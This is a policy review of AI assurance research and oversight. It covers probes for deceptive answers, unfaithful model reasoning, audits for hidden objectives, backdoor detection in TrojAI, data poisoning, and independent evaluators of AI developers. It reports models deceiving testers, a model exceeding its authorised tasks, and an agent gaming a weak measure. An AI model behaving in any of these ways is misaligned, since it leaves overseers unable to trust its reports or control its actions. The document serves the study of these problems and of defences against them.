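A linear probe is one tool for detecting deceptive answers. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the numbers inside the network as it produces each one, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 10% of a model's answers were deceptive, then even at the lower detection rate, only about 0.6% of the answers that the probe passed would be deceptive.

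This would be excellent evidence if the probe worked equally well on deception outside its training examples. But the researchers chose those examples, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the network. A probe also finds only a correlation, so it may respond to something that usually accompanies deception, as the bear classifier responded to snow.

Activation patching tests whether part of a model influences its output. Suppose the benefits-office agent approves one claim and rejects another that differs only in the claimant's income. Researchers run the model on the first claim and save the numbers at one layer, then run it on the second claim with the saved numbers in place of that layer's own. If the answer changes from "reject" to "approve", something in that layer influenced the decision, and researchers can repeat the experiment on smaller parts of the layer to locate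 it. The result applies only to that pair of claims. If the answer doesn't change, the part they replaced may still matter, because the network may calculate the same thing in more than one place.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. The most convenient explanation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this often omits important influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. An officer who read the benefits-office agent's reasons might never learn what decided a claim.

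Explanations that researchers extract from inside a network have problems too. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may take part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts, but Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how unfaithful a simplified account of GPT-2 can be, but only for one layer at a time.

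Auditing experiments test more directly whether these tools find what testers would miss. Seth and Sankarapu describe one in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. That team lacked the tools as well as the data, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questioning did not reveal. Their automated investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, although tools that examined its internals sometimes helped.

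This counts against the idea that only internal evidence can reveal a hidden behaviour. It is less informative about how to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models had one.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which an outside verifier reproduces three kinds of evidence about a model: a probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier would work on secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret, and would publish the result whether or not the evidence holds up. They think agreement between the three would be harder to fake than any single result. They expect the simpler parts to be feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but don't expect the full procedure to be feasible yet for the largest models.

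However, the trial covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". It does not cover "the model has no hidden objective", the claim that motivated the argument. A successful trial would strengthen only claims for which tests already provide good evidence.

### Two judgements in 2026

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out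 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers thus accepted the main claim but replaced much of the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. Such an argument no longer holds once the models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk had already risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

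The evidence about capabilities is also getting weaker. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If developers can no longer show that a model is too weak to do great harm, they will need evidence about its safeguards and objectives, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

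OpenAI made the opposite kind of decision in September, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

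A model that deceives its testers in a behavioural test has shown that it can deceive, and assessors need no theory about hidden objectives to interpret the result. A pass is much harder to interpret, especially after a failure. Suppose a developer retrains a faulty model five times without curing the fault, and each version has a 10% chance of passing anyway. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 41%. To judge a later model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an assessor would want to know how many versions the developer tried and whether it had held back some tests until the end.

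### Who checks the developer

All these judgements depend on what the assessors could see and publish, and the terms changed quickly in late 2026.

| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
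| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot block their reports.

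Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data and freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. By contrast, METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

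In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra wants evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can judge for themselves and tell which evaluators do good work. Redaction matters on this view because outsiders who see only a verdict may not be able to tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one.

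*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

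METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the October review was harsher. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because METR can publish that a company's evidence is inadequate, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

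## What federal research has paid for and found

The US government has treated AI assurance as a research problem since 2016, when it issued its first national AI research plan. The plan called for assurance before AI systems enter widespread use and gave four reasons this would be hard. Systems work in settings too complex to test exhaustively, and some keep learning after they enter service. Programmers may fail to turn what people want into goals for a machine. The people who work with a system also affect how safely it performs.

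In its 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council kept this passage and added one above it about deliberate attacks. It wrote that researchers had learned a great deal about how to make a system do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, but had not learned how to prevent it. The council called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers. It also listed three new research programmes, DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI and SAILS. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

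By 2023 the central question was how much testing is enough for a system that is not deterministic or that nobody can fully explain. The National Science and Technology Council was also concerned that most developers rely on the same few tools, which an attacker could compromise, and that subsystems can interact in harmful ways. It wanted researchers outside the largest companies to be able to study the largest models.

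Each update added problems without removing any. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 chapter on safety and security included a measurable target, such as an error rate to reach by a certain year, so the research has to be judged by what each programme achieved.

### The 2025 Action Plan and the missing research plan

In April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a new version that would cover three to five years and focus on research that industry is unlikely to do. Its examples of such research include "AI standards, security and reliability" but do not name safety.

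*Science of Safe AI* argues that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from it. This argument is more convincing for shared test methods, which help every developer without giving any of them an advantage, than for prompt injection, which AI companies work on because their customers worry about it.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), issued in July, also called for a new research plan. According to the summary in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the White House plan recommended that DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, prioritise interpretability, control and robustness against attack. It also recommended that several agencies build the country's capacity to evaluate AI systems.

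The government does not appear to have published the new research plan by May 2026, which would leave the 2023 plan as the latest. In June 2025, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, posted the public's replies in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), which described the plan as still to come. In January 2026, the House committee cited only the request for comments. The National Science and Technology Council's May report on federal computing research, the *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), does not mention a new plan.

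There has been more progress on the rest of the Action Plan. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 and partly implemented 54, and work continued on 9. The Wilson Center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources. It found the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing a document. It credits CAISI with several published model evaluations but describes no new programme on interpretability, control or robustness.

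### GARD: better tests, but no general defence

DARPA (2019) started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. The agency wanted defences against broad categories of attack, a theory of why networks are vulnerable, and more realistic tests. Intel (2020) and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams under a four-year contract worth several million dollars. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

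DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public products. Armory is a platform for running repeatable attacks against a defence, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a data set for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes, a threat similar to stickers on a barrier. The fourth is a set of sample defences that Google contributed for researchers to study.

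The toolbox began outside GARD, and the programme paid to develop it further, as DARPA (2021) acknowledged. The programme has ended, but developers have since repackaged Armory for general use as *Armory-library*, and DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, told an audience in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". DARPA's page has no figures on how well they work. Even the best image classifiers still mislabel many images altered to fool them, and Nasr and colleagues broke every language-model defence they tested, though these were not necessarily GARD's. The general defence that DARPA wanted in 2019 still does not exist. GARD's lasting contribution is making it easier for researchers to find out that a defence has failed.

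### TrojAI: detectors that worked until the backdoors got weaker

IARPA's TrojAI programme produced much better evidence. It studied whether someone who receives a finished model, without its training data, can tell if the model contains a backdoor. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme and added backdoor removal.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is not an independent assessment, because its authors ran the programme, tested its products or received its funding. But the tests had a good safeguard, because NIST and its partners trained both clean and poisoned models, kept the test models secret, and ran each team's detector on them. The rounds started with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to text, object detection, malware and game-playing agents. Modern language models came last, in April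 2024.

The teams settled on two approaches. Some looked for unusual statistics in a model's parameters, which is fast but requires similar models for comparison and works less well on larger models. Others searched for the trigger, which takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors separated clean from poisoned language models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

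Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a weakness like this would be easy to exploit because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a trigger that works every time. The problem was not universal. In a 2023 round on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors typically lowered a detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

Detectors also tended to be specialized to the round they were built for. They still worked well when a model's design or source data changed, but changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them perform worse. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

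The most useful finding for assurance may be an unplanned one, that clean models often contained what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These are weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them, such as a spurious correlation between cows and grassy backgrounds. They caused false alarms, but an attacker could also exploit them. A company deciding whether to install the obstacle detector would want to know about such a weakness even if nobody had planted it.

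TrojAI did not solve the problem of removing backdoors from models. One of the more promising methods makes a model forget its task by training it on wrong labels, then retrains it on clean data. Methods like this made triggers work less often while keeping most of the model's accuracy, but nobody could guarantee that a backdoor was gone. The programme produced many papers and public data sets of clean and poisoned models. Outside researchers participated less than its organisers had hoped.

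### Autonomous vehicles, privacy and safe learning

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, funded research on how to assure vehicles and aircraft with learned components, both at design time and in operation. It partly funded two neural-network verifiers, NNV and Reluplex's successor, Marabou. IARPA announced SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) together with TrojAI in December 2018. SAILS dealt with attacks that reveal private training data.

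The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme aimed more broadly to find rigorous ways of making learning-based autonomous systems safe. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners. Through calls in 2023 and 2024, the foundation selected researchers mostly from control engineering and formal verification.

The researchers met in February 2025, along with others working on AI safety. The meeting's report, *Science of Safe AI*, lists as unsolved how to define safety for a given use, build it into training, check it and defend it. The grants had run for two years at most, so the list is little evidence of whether they will succeed. The report also objects, as the National Academies committee did, that research on robust vision concentrates on small changes to pixels.

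The programme may matter most for the people it brought together. Developers of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the leading verifiers, attended the meeting, though that doesn't show that the programme paid for their work on those tools.

### Hard problems and outdated models

When IARPA announced TrojAI, the largest language models had a few hundred million parameters. Its researchers could not study large modern models until Meta released the parameters of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and they ran their first test on such models 14 months later. TrojAI never covered agents, reasoning models or any model above 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is about 140 times that size.

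This explains only some of the disappointing results. If a method also failed on the older models it was designed for, the problem itself is hard.

| Still unsolved | Result on the models studied | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general defence against altered images | Attacks still succeed on small image classifiers | Hard problem |
| Removing a backdoor with certainty | No guarantee for any kind of model | Hard problem |
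| Telling planted weaknesses from natural ones | False alarms continued throughout TrojAI | Hard problem |
| Detecting backdoors in the largest models | Good on many small models, unreliable on some language models | Both |
| Detecting backdoors in agents | Not tested | The programme ended too early |

Better timing would have helped only partly with the problem in the fourth row. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, at least in certain simple networks, so even a larger programme could not have produced a detector that always works.

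Whether research is outdated also depends on who needs it. The obstacle detector is still an image network, so it could face attacks like GARD's patches and those in TrojAI's early rounds. Both programmes are much less useful to the benefits office. Its agent runs on a far larger model, and its most pressing danger is prompt injection, which neither programme set out to stop.

### CAISI tests current models

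CAISI is less likely to fall behind in this way, because AI companies give it access to their models before and after release. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and revised its duties. It now makes voluntary agreements with companies, evaluates American and foreign models, and helps write guidelines. It also chairs a group of agencies that test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

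Its most relevant work for the benefits office concerns agents. Besides the replica office described earlier, CAISI has built an automated attacker that uses evolutionary search, varying the most promising attacks to produce better ones. The tool measures how much searching is needed to find an attack that works. This is more informative than a success rate on a fixed list of attacks, because it indicates how much effort an attack would take. NIST reports that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers, which agrees with Nasr and colleagues' results.

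CAISI has also drafted guidelines on automated evaluations, and NIST has published reports on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. These documents could help an office decide how many test cases it needs. A request for advice on securing agents drew about 400 responses.

General assurance is not CAISI's main job. Of the five focus areas it listed in March 2026, three concern the adoption of American AI, its international position and competition with China. The other two are secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure.

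NIST's March 2026 overview doesn't give CAISI's budget or staff numbers, and federal research accounts don't separate CAISI from the rest of NIST. Those accounts list an estimated $47.1 million for NIST's AI research in 2025 and a request for $47.8 million for 2026.

### What the government spends

No federal figure isolates spending on AI safety, security or assurance. The most recent figures for AI research spending are in the National Science and Technology Council's budget supplement of May 2026. The table shows the sum of the supplement's two categories of AI research for each fiscal year.

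| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research classed as AI | $2.24 billion | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion |
| AI research classed under other subjects | $1.67 billion | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion |
| Total | $3.91 billion | $4.19 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Share for safety, security or assurance | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Agencies assign their spending to 12 subjects, including AI. "Security and resilience of AI systems" is a focus area within AI, but the accounts don't break down spending by focus area. Work on assurance can also fall under other subjects. Research on verifying the obstacle detector might count as AI, robotics, or "networked physical systems", whose description mentions assured autonomy.

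Outsiders can't tell whether DARPA classed GARD as AI or as something else, such as cybersecurity. If it was classed as AI, the $10 million requested for 2024 was about 3% of the agency's $322 million in that category. TrojAI's costs are probably missing, because the tables have no row for IARPA.

Labels can also overstate spending on assurance. DefenseScoop reported that the White House requested $310 million in fiscal 2025 for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy technology". DARPA expected to spend $324 million that year on everything it classed as AI, so "trustworthy" probably described most of the agency's AI research, including work that has little to do with assurance.

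The 2026 request would cut total AI research funding by about a third. The National Science Foundation, which funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would see its AI research funding fall 42%, from $890 million to $517 million. These are proposals, and the council notes that agencies tend to spend more than the request in high-priority areas. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that a September 2025 White House memo put AI and quantum computing at the top of the research priorities for fiscal 2027. But the accounts don't show what assurance research receives now, so nobody outside the agencies could tell from them whether its funding had risen or fallen.

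## Choosing what federal research should address next

An official who funds AI assurance research can ask of every proposal whether companies would do the work, and publish it, without the grant. If they would, the money is better spent elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested a similar test in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), its advice on the federal research plan. Publication matters because a company can use a secret method to protect its own models, but that doesn't help a benefits office that buys from a different company.

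### Would companies do the work anyway?

CNAS estimates that American companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. That is about 28 times what the federal government spent on AI research that year, although not all of the private money went to research. Federal funding therefore matters only for research that companies don't fund.

Companies usually fix the failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a car that crashes. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to neglect basic research on why models develop unexpected abilities, because it earns little in the short term. Kraprayoon also expects them to neglect failures that arise when many agents interact, because nobody knows who would be liable.

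National security provides another argument. DARPA points out that military systems may have to act faster than people can supervise and work with old equipment, in situations where mistakes kill. It argues that companies neglect the resulting research problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. That claim is too broad, since OpenAI and Anthropic already spend heavily on one of the problems DARPA lists, defending interactive systems against attackers who adapt.

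One argument for restraint in federal funding is that companies have the best models, the most computing power and much of the expertise. A university team may spend two years on a small model and solve a problem that larger models don't have. Another argument is that public money can replace private money. DARPA tells companies that its new programme will let them draw on the country's best university researchers, and a company that gets this help free might cut its own safety budget. Both are good reasons to demand access to models in return for public research, but neither is evidence that companies would do the neglected work.

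The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, objects that the federal plan concentrates too much on preventing harm. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) argues that making AI safer doesn't ensure that anyone will find it useful, and that adoption should be the guiding goal. But its main example supports assurance research. The Veterans Health Administration was piloting a tool that answers diabetic patients' questions, and the agency's staff could find many techniques for making such a tool reliable but little research on which ones matter most. The benefits office has the same problem. Research that linked design choices to measured results would help it adopt an agent and judge whether the agent is safe.

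### Three research agendas

The National Academies committee identified ten research gaps concerning learned components in physical systems. It found little guidance in academic papers, standards or engineering practice on testing the whole system where people will use it, as distinct from testing the model alone. It also found that researchers have mainly studied how models perform in expected conditions. They have begun to study slightly unfamiliar conditions, but have done very little work on recovery from surprises.

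AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with help from CAISI. Five of its fifteen challenges concern interpretability, five concern control and five concern robustness against attack. One challenge is to develop a method for finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, when investigators cannot see inside the model. If the benefits-office agent wrote a wrong note in January and stopped a family's payment in June, an investigator would need such a method.

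*Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 workshop report, covers robots, healthcare and language models. It calls for collaboration among specialists in formal proof, learning theory, language models and human behaviour. It describes data poisoning of agents and robots as underexplored compared with prompt injection.

| Subject | National Academies | AI Forge | *Science of Safe AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main systems | Vehicles, robots and other machines | Agents and large models for national security | Robots, medical systems and language models |
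| Tests that reflect real use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining what a model does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring a model's uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing requirements | Tools for specifying data | Capturing what the operator intends | Languages for rules that depend on context |
| Proofs about neural networks | Yes | No, though it wants provably secure sandboxes | Yes |
| Deliberate attacks | Not among the ten gaps | Five challenges | Yes |
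| Leaks of training data | No | No, though it covers leaks by agents at work | Briefly |
| Numerical targets | None | None | None |

The strongest agreement among the research agendas is on tests that reflect real use. Safety engineers, academics, AI companies and defence agencies each contributed to at least one agenda, so more than one group probably shares this priority.

Civilian office software gets the least attention. The National Academies committee left out chatbots and other purely digital systems, and AI Forge chose its challenges to meet military and intelligence needs. The benefits office could still use some of AI Forge's results, such as a sandbox that keeps data from one task out of another. But nobody in the programme is responsible for finding out whether an agent can judge a disability claim.

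None of the agendas ranks its problems by value for money, and a longer list would not help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) mentions an expert survey covering 105 areas of research on reliability and security. An official can fund only a few of these areas and needs a way to tell afterwards whether the money achieved anything.

### How AI Forge works

The White House's 2025 Action Plan called for a programme of this kind. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the challenges. The National Science Foundation and DARPA announced the programme in June. Matthew Marge, who manages it for DARPA, argued that the work is hard to do without both the companies' scale and the universities' depth. The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months.

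Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, sends each call for proposals to the universities that have joined. A governing council chooses the best short proposals, hears those teams at a "Pitch Day" and selects the winners. Each winner gets a 12-month contract and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* (2026) by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. One project at that limit for each of the fifteen challenges would cost $22.5 million, about 0.5% of estimated federal spending on AI research in 2025.

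Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. This spreads the money across more universities and keeps the number of proposals manageable, but a university with five strong groups has to choose between them before any outside expert has read their ideas. Federally funded research centres cannot take part, which excludes Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute but not the university itself.

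By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined and the first round had closed, but GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* (2026) listed no active projects and reported that the organisers had not yet published the next round's schedule. In late October, DARPA's page on the programme still listed no awards. It is therefore too early to judge AI Forge by its results.

DARPA's one-year contracts suit a team that wants to build a defence and see whether it survives attack. They suit verification less well, since researchers took nine years to get from Reluplex to the verifiers of 2026. The agency could renew successful projects, but a team that expects to need five years may not apply.

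### Four targets an agency could fund

"Improve robustness" is a poor research target because almost any result would count as progress. A better target includes a measured baseline and a test that the researchers could fail. The table gives targets of this kind for four of the broad gaps. The baselines come from published experiments, and the three-year targets are suggestions that an agency could tighten or relax.

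| Gap | Measure | Present value | Target in three years | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification at scale | Share of properties that a verifier proves for an object detector | 66 of 72, on images of 52 by 52 pixels | The same share on images of 520 by 520 pixels | The share is lower, or the verifier "proves" a property that is false |
| Resistance to adaptive attack | Share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within 200 attempts | 36 of 40, with filters on | At most 5% | An attacker who knows the defence succeeds in more |
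| Influence of poisoned data | Fewest documents that plant a working backdoor in a language model | 250 worked and 100 failed | 10,000 | An outside team succeeds with fewer |
| Evaluations that predict performance in use | Share of forecasts that contain the failure rate later seen in use | Unknown | 90% | Five or more misses in 20 forecasts |

Researchers could reach the verification target by training a detector that is easy to verify but too inaccurate to use on the road. The agency should therefore set a minimum accuracy for the detector. At least half the properties should concern rain, fog and low sun. The organisers should include some networks with known faults and require each proof to pass a separate checking program. Public money makes sense because any manufacturer could use a better verifier, including competitors of the company that paid for it.

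Companies already have good reasons to build defences against adaptive attacks. The agency would do better to fund the attackers and the test site, since a company gains little by publishing how a rival's model fails. If an attacker fails in all of 60 new scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the attacker's success rate. The defended agent must also finish nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, or a team could pass by building an agent that refuses everything. DARPA wants defences that make attacks require more resources, so testers should record how much computing each successful attack needed.

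The poisoning experiments can be fairly cheap. Model size hardly affected the number of documents needed to poison a model, so researchers could run most trials on small models and confirm the result on a few large ones. The outside team should also try to plant harmful behaviour, not just gibberish. Since success in these trials would not be a guarantee, an agency could separately fund work on provable limits, such as those from Levine and Feizi's voting method. It should also reward a proof that some limit is impossible to reach, so that later programmes don't pay to attempt it.

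The forecasts require organisation more than new methods. Before the benefits office switches on its agent, the developer might forecast between 20 and 60 errors per 100,000 claims. The office would keep the forecast sealed, audit a random sample of decisions for six months, and compare the results with the forecast. To stop developers from giving uselessly wide ranges, the agency could require the upper figure to be at most five times the lower. If each range had a 90% chance of being right and the forecasts were independent, five or more out of 20 would miss only about 4% of the time.

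Forecasts of serious errors are harder to check because the errors are rarer. If they occur in 4 claims out of 100,000, an office that handles 60,000 claims in six months would expect two or three, too few to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Several offices would have to pool their records. Companies cannot easily arrange this themselves, because the records belong to their customers.

### When AI does the research

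AI systems now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Each of those faults came with a way to measure it. An agent can try hundreds of remedies if it can score each one, so good measures have become more valuable and new ideas for remedies less valuable. The same methods may not work on the largest models. Even so, the result is a reason to spend public money on measures, test sites and access to models, which both human and automated researchers need.

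Automating safety research also makes bad measures more dangerous, because an automated researcher could exploit a weak one, as OpenAI's Codex agent did with its lookup table. Test sites therefore need some tests that the agents never see, and someone has to keep writing new ones. In July 2026 NIST started a service that grades models on data that developers don't have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). An agency could test defences and monitors the same way.

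AI systems are much worse at choosing which research to do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model may have had little skill.

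Agencies should therefore keep human experts on their selection panels. But if AI can write proposals faster than those experts can read them, agencies will also need to rely less on proposals. One way is to pay for measured results, which anyone can check without predicting which idea will work.

DARPA has made the evaluation of AI-generated science one of AI Forge's challenges. It wants systems that produce a traceable record of evidence for each result, and tests of whether automated judges are reliable. Both would help an agency that receives a thousand claimed improvements to a defence but has time to check only twenty.

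Funding only measured results would leave out problems that nobody can yet measure. For example, no metric defines what counts as improper disclosure when an AI agent replies to a claimant's daughter writing on her mother's behalf. Part of the budget should go to work on such problems, and funders should accept that the first result may be a better definition.

### Ways to pay, and what to ask for in return

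Prizes suit the verification target because the agency pays only if someone reaches it. But they favour teams that can afford to work unpaid, so a university laboratory would also need a small grant and computing time at the start. Prizes are a poor fit for the forecasting target because the audits have to continue for years, whoever wins.

Kraprayoon recommends fast grants for early ideas, and cites an older National Science Foundation scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results. That figure would be more persuasive if compared with the rate for ordinary grants. The memo also proposes a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would run the fast grants. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million as a pilot. It seems a reasonable experiment, since a fellow who chooses grants badly can be replaced at the end of a fixed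 term.

According to the memo, agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. That would be about $210 million to $420 million, based on the 2025 estimate of $4.19 billion. Federal accounts don't show how much assurance research receives now, so agencies would have to count it first. Otherwise, they could meet the target by relabelling old projects.

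MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, proposes a network of assurance laboratories, each serving one sector. A laboratory for public benefits could maintain a replica office for every agency to use. MITRE stands to benefit from this advice, since it also recommends giving centres like its own a leading role. The idea is still good, because otherwise fifty offices would each build their own replica, and most of the replicas would be poor. MITRE's larger proposal, for federal laboratories that would train new models on government data, is mainly about making AI more capable, so the case for funding it with money meant for assurance is weaker.

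Access to models is harder to buy. Kraprayoon suggests a consortium in which companies contribute models and computing credits. In return, they would get publicly funded research on their problems, early access to the results and full rights to sell products based on them. AI Forge, announced a year later, is similar, but teams are expected to release their results under open-source licences. Open release suits assurance better because anyone can use and check the work, but it gives companies less reason to contribute, since their competitors get the same results.

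AI Forge provides cloud computing. Its published answers to applicants mention credits for using models, but not access to a closed model's parameters. Credits are enough for a team that attacks a model through its inputs. A team that wants to use probes or activation patching needs access to the model's internals, and without it would have to use open models. CNAS recommends expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing time, though it acknowledges that the pilot offers only a fraction of the computing that leading companies have. Expanding it would help teams study the internals of open models, but not closed ones.

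A funding agency should settle researchers' access to a company's models before it awards any money. For each project, the company could agree in writing which model the team will study, whether the team can see its parameters, and what the team may publish. An agency that cannot get such an agreement should choose questions that researchers can answer using open models.

### Two bills in the Senate

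In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI in law; at present a commerce secretary can rename the centre and change its duties. The centre would catalogue existing measures of AI systems, test whether they work, and help build test sites with allies. The bill also provides for a consortium of companies and researchers, and for federal "grand challenges" in AI. It would give NIST no new enforcement powers.

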